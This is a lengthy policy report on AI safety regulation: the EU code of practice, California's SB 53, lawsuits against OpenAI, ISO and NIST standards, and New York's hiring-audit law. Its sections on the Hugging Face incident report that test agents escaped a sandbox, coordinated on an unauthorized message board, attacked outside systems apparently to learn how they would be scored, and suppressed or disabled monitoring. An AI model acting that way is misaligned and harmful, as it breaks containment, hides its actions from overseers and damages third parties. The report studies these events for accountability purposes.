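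Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI met this deadline by comparing the date of its report with the date it learned that its models were involved.

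### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Critics say the system leaves the most important decision with the developers. The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored. They also want the AI Office to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

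The code supports much of this criticism. It does not set a maximum number of expected deaths or a maximum probability of catastrophe. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set their risk tiers differently, reach opposite conclusions about release, and both comply if they justified their decisions well.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margin. The AI Office can reject that judgment. Under a voluntary framework, a company could call a risk acceptable without explaining why to anyone. The AI Office also receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, and can ask for more of the test results behind it.

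The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if it argues that a model is safe because attackers cannot get past its filters, it could name a successful attack on the filters as one such condition, and it would have to update its report if one occurred. This requirement makes part of the company's reasoning testable even though the EU has set no limit of its own.

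That is a substantial advance on the voluntary frameworks, but its value depends on the AI Office rejecting weak justifications. The office has not yet published a decision rejecting one, so companies have little guidance on how strong their arguments need to be. The open letter is right to demand independent checks, because a regulator that cannot verify a company's test results can judge only whether the company's argument is consistent.

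## California's frontier AI law and the suit against OpenAI

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking the safety policy the company wrote for itself. Like the EU, the state sets no limit on how much risk a developer may accept. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

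### Who has to do what

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a framework, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue can train an equally dangerous model without writing one.

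AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many separate small frauds would therefore not count, even if their combined losses exceeded $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

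| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" |
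| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations | Large developers | Monthly updates to the person who reported |

Some of these duties are easy to test. If a large developer released a model today without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, the attorney general could seek a fine without interpreting the company's promises.

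Nobody else can bring such a case, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the statute does not explain how to count violations. A company that promised a monthly test and skipped it for a year might have committed one violation or twelve.

### Fined for its own words

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of internal use. A company could probably cover outside assessments by writing that it uses them where appropriate, and it would then be very hard to fine the company for not using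 them.

An exact promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article by Gallagher, reports that a week after xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9% of the time. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, and if xAI and its model had met the law's size thresholds, the attorney general could have built a case on those two published numbers, despite xAI's argument that the limit did not cover coding models. The limit is now gone, so the same release would give the attorney general much weaker grounds for a case.

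A violation is harder to prove when a commitment has no numerical threshold, as in a dispute over Google's framework. The framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then said it had also run additional ones. More than doubling a score looks like a material increase on any ordinary reading, but Google could argue that one reasoning test has little to do with catastrophic risk.

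Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI's document for California, published in May 2026, leaves out the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development of the most dangerous models. Both companies could have done this without bad faith, since a company that puts its most detailed promises in the document the state enforces risks fines that a rival with vaguer promises does not face.

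SB 53 makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework, because the company must publish and justify any material change. But the company has 30 days after the change to do this, so it could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers the absence of prescribed standards a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good ones. That is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but not to leave companies' compliance with their own rules unchecked. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

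They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In his 2024 veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Newsom had written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in early 2026, about 730,000 times the maximum fine.

Without audits, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal a broken promise. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's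 general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the new protections.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early test of the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model internally at large scale. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without these safeguards.

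OpenAI had already set out its defence in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group supported its conclusion about autonomy.

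The system card also acknowledges that OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's account suggests that it had not met the requirement. Its defence therefore depends almost entirely on the extra condition about autonomy.

OpenAI had no threshold and no robust test for that condition. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that the model's cyberattack tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

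On OpenAI's preferred reading, its requirement was close to untestable, because without a threshold nobody could establish that any model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards. OpenAI could fairly argue that a model's autonomy can improve without becoming dangerous, and that the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's note partly supports him, because OpenAI concedes there that the text could give readers the impression that the safeguards were required. A court might hold a company to the more natural reading of words it drafted itself, or hesitate to impose a fine over unclear wording. SB 53's good-faith exception would not help OpenAI much, because it covers false statements and does not mention failures to follow a framework.

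The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public record of a penalty for the release. OpenAI promised to clarify the rule in a later version of the Preparedness Framework, then in May named a different document as its California framework.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

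METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

The attack shows why a safeguard for internal use should not depend on an ability that the developer cannot measure, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model. Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the July models also appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If they were right, the Preparedness Framework called for a halt to development. OpenAI's California document does not include that instruction.

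A cyberattack by hundreds of runaway agents may not even be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The statute covers four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

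Public accounts of the attack describe no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so the fourth kind fits best. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so that exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped from a sandbox. A later disclosure comes closer to the definition. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

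This gap is partly deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that, before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers therefore may not have to report a near miss, even if it reveals a weakness that could later cause a disaster.

### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court.

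The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so a plaintiff can use it to pursue violations of other laws. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

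The deception claim compares what OpenAI told the public with what Bonta says it did. All of the following are the state's allegations.

| What OpenAI assured the public | What California says happened |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
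| Its sandboxes were secure enough to prevent a breakout | It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed the public models' safeguards during training and testing |

The first assurance would be the easiest to test if OpenAI made it in those words. Its logs should show whether a person or automated system was watching the agents during the two-and-a-half-day attack. The claim that safeguards were "appropriate" is much harder to disprove, because OpenAI could argue that a test of a model's hacking skills is useless if the model refuses to hack. The complaint's opening mostly paraphrases the assurances, but the legal claim will depend on OpenAI's exact words and how the public would have understood them.

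Deception law also covers promises that SB 53 might miss. SB 53 exempts a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Under the unfair competition law, a business practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead the public, whatever the company intended. A developer with a vague official framework can therefore still face a claim over confident statements in a blog post. But companies may respond by publishing fewer details about their safeguards beyond the minimum that SB 53 requires.

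The nuisance claim requires Bonta to show that OpenAI's way of testing its models unreasonably endangers the public. He does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He lists other targets, including databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health records. The complaint also alleges that, in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

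Bonta says OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to his office, which could help him show a pattern. How much it helps depends on how serious the incidents were, since opening a forbidden web page is a much less dangerous loss of control than breaking into a hospital database. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information about how serious they were. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

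If California wins, the remedies could go well beyond SB 53's fines. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. A court could, for example, require live monitoring of every agent with hacking skills. That rule could be tested and enforced, and OpenAI would not be free to rewrite it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

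The first point has some merit, because an Anthropic model also broke into outside organisations during tests, and a state that wants safer testing should care about every developer. But it doesn't answer the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. The improvements since July may affect what a judge orders, but they cannot show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. Whether the company cooperated should be easier to establish, since the court can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

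The case was less than three weeks old in early December. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due and the claims remained untested.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, to cover monitoring during training and evaluation, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. But the request addressed a real weakness in the law, because SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models still in testing.

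Other states have also relied on general laws rather than laws on frontier AI. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety. The claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

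These cases still require officials who can interpret logs and test results. The lawyers Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Under the terms she announced, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She also announced an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

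New York's higher fine is still tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The office could make more difference, because its staff would have the ongoing job of checking whether companies follow their frameworks. But New York's law shares the main weakness of California's, since a developer that writes a vague framework has less to comply with.

Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for Congress to override those laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards in their place.

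Canceling SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already overrides it, and SB 53 explicitly gives way in either case. An executive order or a set of recommendations is not enough. A federal law aimed only at AI-specific rules might leave general laws on deception and nuisance in place. California could then no longer fine developers for ignoring their own frameworks, but it could still bring the kind of case it has brought against OpenAI.

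## Standards that certify a process

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use national and international standards. Two of the best known for AI are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard issued in December 2023, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both describe how an organisation should handle risk, but neither sets a level of safety that an AI system must reach, so a company could follow either one carefully and still release a dangerous product.

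### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit tests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI, choose controls, keep records and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body then checks whether the organisation does these things.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants a certificate. It would go through roughly these steps:

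1. The company lists where it develops or uses AI and compares its current practices with the standard. BSI, a certification body, calls this a gap analysis.
2. It writes the missing policies and procedures. For bias, it might decide that staff must test every new version of the software and that a named manager must approve the result.
3. It audits itself, and senior managers review how well the system works. DNV's *The 8 steps to certification* puts both before the outside audit.
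4. It applies to an accredited certification body, which works out how many days the audit needs. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the number varies with several factors.
5. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready for the full audit, as Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* explains.
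6. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. The auditor might pick three recent versions of the software and ask for the bias test and the manager's approval for each. If one test is missing, the company has to fix the problem.
7. The company receives a certificate that lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

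Now suppose the records are complete but show that the software selects women half as often as men, and the company's written criteria allow this. The auditor can ask how the company chose those criteria and whether it considered the effect on applicants, but the standard sets no limit that would make the company fail. A competitor with much fairer software could fail the audit because it kept no records.

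DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* says a certificate demonstrates a customer's commitment to "safe, responsible and ethical" AI. It also describes the benefit as "structured process governance", which is much closer to what an auditor can establish.

Process audits are still useful because many failures in company frameworks have been procedural. For example, an auditor comparing Anthropic's schedule with its records would have found the three-day delay in its evaluations even if the company had not disclosed it.

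A company that fails its audit loses the certificate, which matters if its customers insist on one. Microsoft requires some of its suppliers to have it, so a supplier that failed could lose its contract. But the audited company pays the certification body and can choose a different one next time.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023 and divided the work into four functions.

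| Function | What the organisation does | Example for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Name the manager who can withdraw a version |
| Map | Works out how people will use the system and whom it could harm | List the jobs and groups of applicants it will affect |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | Compare selection rates between groups |
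| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, and how | Retrain the model or stop using it |

*Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the New York City Public Advocate, quotes NIST's definition of risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the seriousness of its consequences. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It also does not certify or audit companies, so a company can say it "aligns with" NIST's framework after adopting only the parts it likes.

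Some state laws give the framework more force. Under Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through an internal review can avoid liability for it if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence and also accepted ISO/IEC 42001. These clauses reward companies for having a risk process, but a court will struggle to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a document that has no pass mark. A customer can avoid that difficulty by writing specific tests into a contract instead of citing the framework as a whole.

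In July 2025, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The revision would shorten the list of harms companies are expected to consider, without adding a threshold for any of them.

### Europe's late standards

The European standards have a stronger legal role. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or grading exams, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into technical requirements. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. Signing the code of practice does not give a company this presumption. A regulator can still challenge a company that follows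 the standard, but has to overcome the presumption.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these documents by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, they agreed to let some drafts skip the usual final vote, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Their draft on quality management went out for public comment that same month. Until the Commission cites a finished standard, a company that follows a draft gets no legal presumption of compliance.

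The delay arose partly because the Commission made its request a year before legislators adopted the Act, so the committees were drafting against a text that was still changing. They also work by consensus among national delegations and had to cover about ten subjects at once.

Standards for the AI Act could not simply copy the international ones, because the Act defines risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a company can read that as its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A hiring company could therefore manage risk well under the ISO definition by protecting its sales and reputation, while doing little for the applicants it wrongly rejects.

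The digital omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in large part because the standards were late. When the standards arrive, they may specify how to measure accuracy more often than how much accuracy is enough, since a single threshold would be unlikely to suit both exam grading and medical triage.

### What frameworks and risk standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk standards. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with co-authors from SaferAI, whose scoring criteria draw on the same tradition of risk management. It mostly sets aside ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard governs how an organisation runs its processes in general.

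| Subject | Company frameworks | Risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding dangers, without a list |
| When to act | Thresholds for specific capabilities, often with little justification | Justified criteria based on likelihood and severity |
| Testing | Evaluations of models, sometimes with quick checks that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, whose results feed an estimate of the risk |
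| Safeguards | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release | A plan for choosing measures, checking that they work and judging the remaining risk |
| Outside testing | Promised in some cases | Rarely mentioned |

The most important gap in the frameworks is that they don't link test scores to amounts of risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't convert a model's score on virology troubleshooting into a probability that someone will make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that the levels in different frameworks, or for different dangers in the same framework, represent equal amounts of risk.

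Aviation rules set a complete criterion by limiting catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. ISO 31000 sets no such limit. A developer that adopted it would have to explain its limit for risk but could choose that limit itself.

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has a rule that AI developers could adopt immediately. A manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically assessing how the differences between the two devices could affect safety. AI developers often rely on tests of earlier models, as Google first did when it updated Deep Think. Under a similar rule, Google would have needed a written comparison of the two versions, which an auditor could have asked to see.

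Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. A standard that listed today's best cyberattack test would probably be obsolete before its first review, but a rule that developers must justify their choice of test would last longer. That is a good reason for standards to concentrate on process, though it means the numbers will have to come from other sources.

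### A law with a number: hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a numerical bias audit of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

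The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most frequently selected group. The city gives an example in Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in which a tool screens résumés:

Men: 667 selected ÷ 1,390 applicants = 48.0%

Women: 555 selected ÷ 1,181 applicants = 47.0%

Impact ratio for women: 47.0 ÷ 48.0 = 0.98

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. In this example, the ratio for women as a whole is well above 0.8. But the auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, and the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 52.2% of white men, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised that ratio to 0.90, which shows how sensitive the results are for small groups.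 The law lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. In the city's second example, a "culture fit" tool gives Asian women a ratio of only 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

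The law specifies a metric, a yearly deadline, an outside tester and a fine, but no threshold and no trigger for action. Naver's quarterly check had the same weakness, since a bad result had no consequences.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every bias audit from the law's first sixteen months and found 116, in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

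In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because the 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so if 4% were low, there would be an average of slightly more than one low ratio per report.

An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some audits used invented data, which the law permits when real data is too scarce. In one of these, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the result provided no information about the tool.

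Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group:

Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

Highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

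In the city's résumé example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 51.7% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 26.6% to 65.6%, depending on how many of the 250 were selected. The ratio would then be between 0.51 and 1.27, so we can't tell from the published 0.84 whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

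The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

### Why silence was not a breach

The larger gap is that few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. About 5% of the employers had an audit report, but outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know which companies the law applies to.

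A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could buy identical software, and one could escape the law by telling recruiters to weigh the score slightly less. An employer without an audit may therefore have no tool that the law covers, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

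Employers also have a reason not to publish their results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue, and the damages could be far larger than the fine for not publishing, which the study puts at no more than $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). Employers with good results risk less by publishing them, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### The comptroller's check

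Enforcement of the law relied on complaints, and almost nobody complained. A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits under the law.

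The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as auditor independence and data quality. A definite written requirement made the second review possible, because both reviewers could check the same published audits against the same rule, but it could not ensure that the first review was done competently. The department knew of the 32 companies from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All of them had already published audits, so the review missed employers that had published nothing.

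Before the audit came out, the department's head had explained part of the problem to the city council, testifying that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the comptroller found that the department seldom asked it to.

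After the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review bias audits more closely. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller had found. Those refusals weaken its claim, because the department mostly relies on complaints to a hotline that loses them, and so has little evidence of whether violations are widespread.

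WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more staff, a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Better inspectors could catch missing and careless audits, but they still could not fine an employer under Local Law 144 for a bad ratio.

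Other states have not copied the audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about hiring tools but not to test them for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has gone further by prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever process they follow. But Illinois does not make employers calculate or publish selection rates, so an applicant who suspects discrimination may have no figures to show it.

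## National AI strategies and summit declarations

A national AI strategy binds only the government that adopts it, and the penalty for missing a target is political. The British and Chinese strategies contain numbers on computing power and adoption that outsiders could check, but their safety clauses have none. The American strategy has few numbers on any of these subjects. The US government made a more exact safety commitment a year later, but it depends on a secret threshold.

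### Six clauses from three strategies

Britain's AI strategy is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The government committed itself to the plan's 50 recommendations, one of which is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. The UK government's progress summary, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), gives the target as 420 exaFLOPs, compared with 21 in 2025 and 2 in 2024. An exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Reaching the target from the 2025 level requires growth of about 82% a year for five years (1.82⁵ ≈ 20).

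An auditor could inspect the machines and add up their speeds. The government would have to measure those speeds at the same arithmetic precision each time, because many AI chips run about twice as fast at lower precision. The plan's main safety clause is much looser. It recommends that the government continue to support and grow its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, but it doesn't specify a budget or a number of tests, so a small annual rise in funding would satisfy it.

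China's "AI Plus" plan has two numerical targets, both for adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it doesn't define the rate. If three-quarters of Chinese adults owned an AI-equipped phone in 2027 but only a fifth of factories used agents, the government could report that it had hit or missed the target, depending on whether it counted people or factories. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the figures as adoption in key sectors, which is different from the share of people who own a device.

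The Chinese plan's clause on computing power calls for breakthroughs in chips and very large computing clusters but gives no figures or dates. The safety clause is just as general. It covers opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and calls for better monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, to be achieved through government guidance and "industry self-discipline". A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises but attaches no number to its promise to "comprehensively enhance safety and security governance capabilities".

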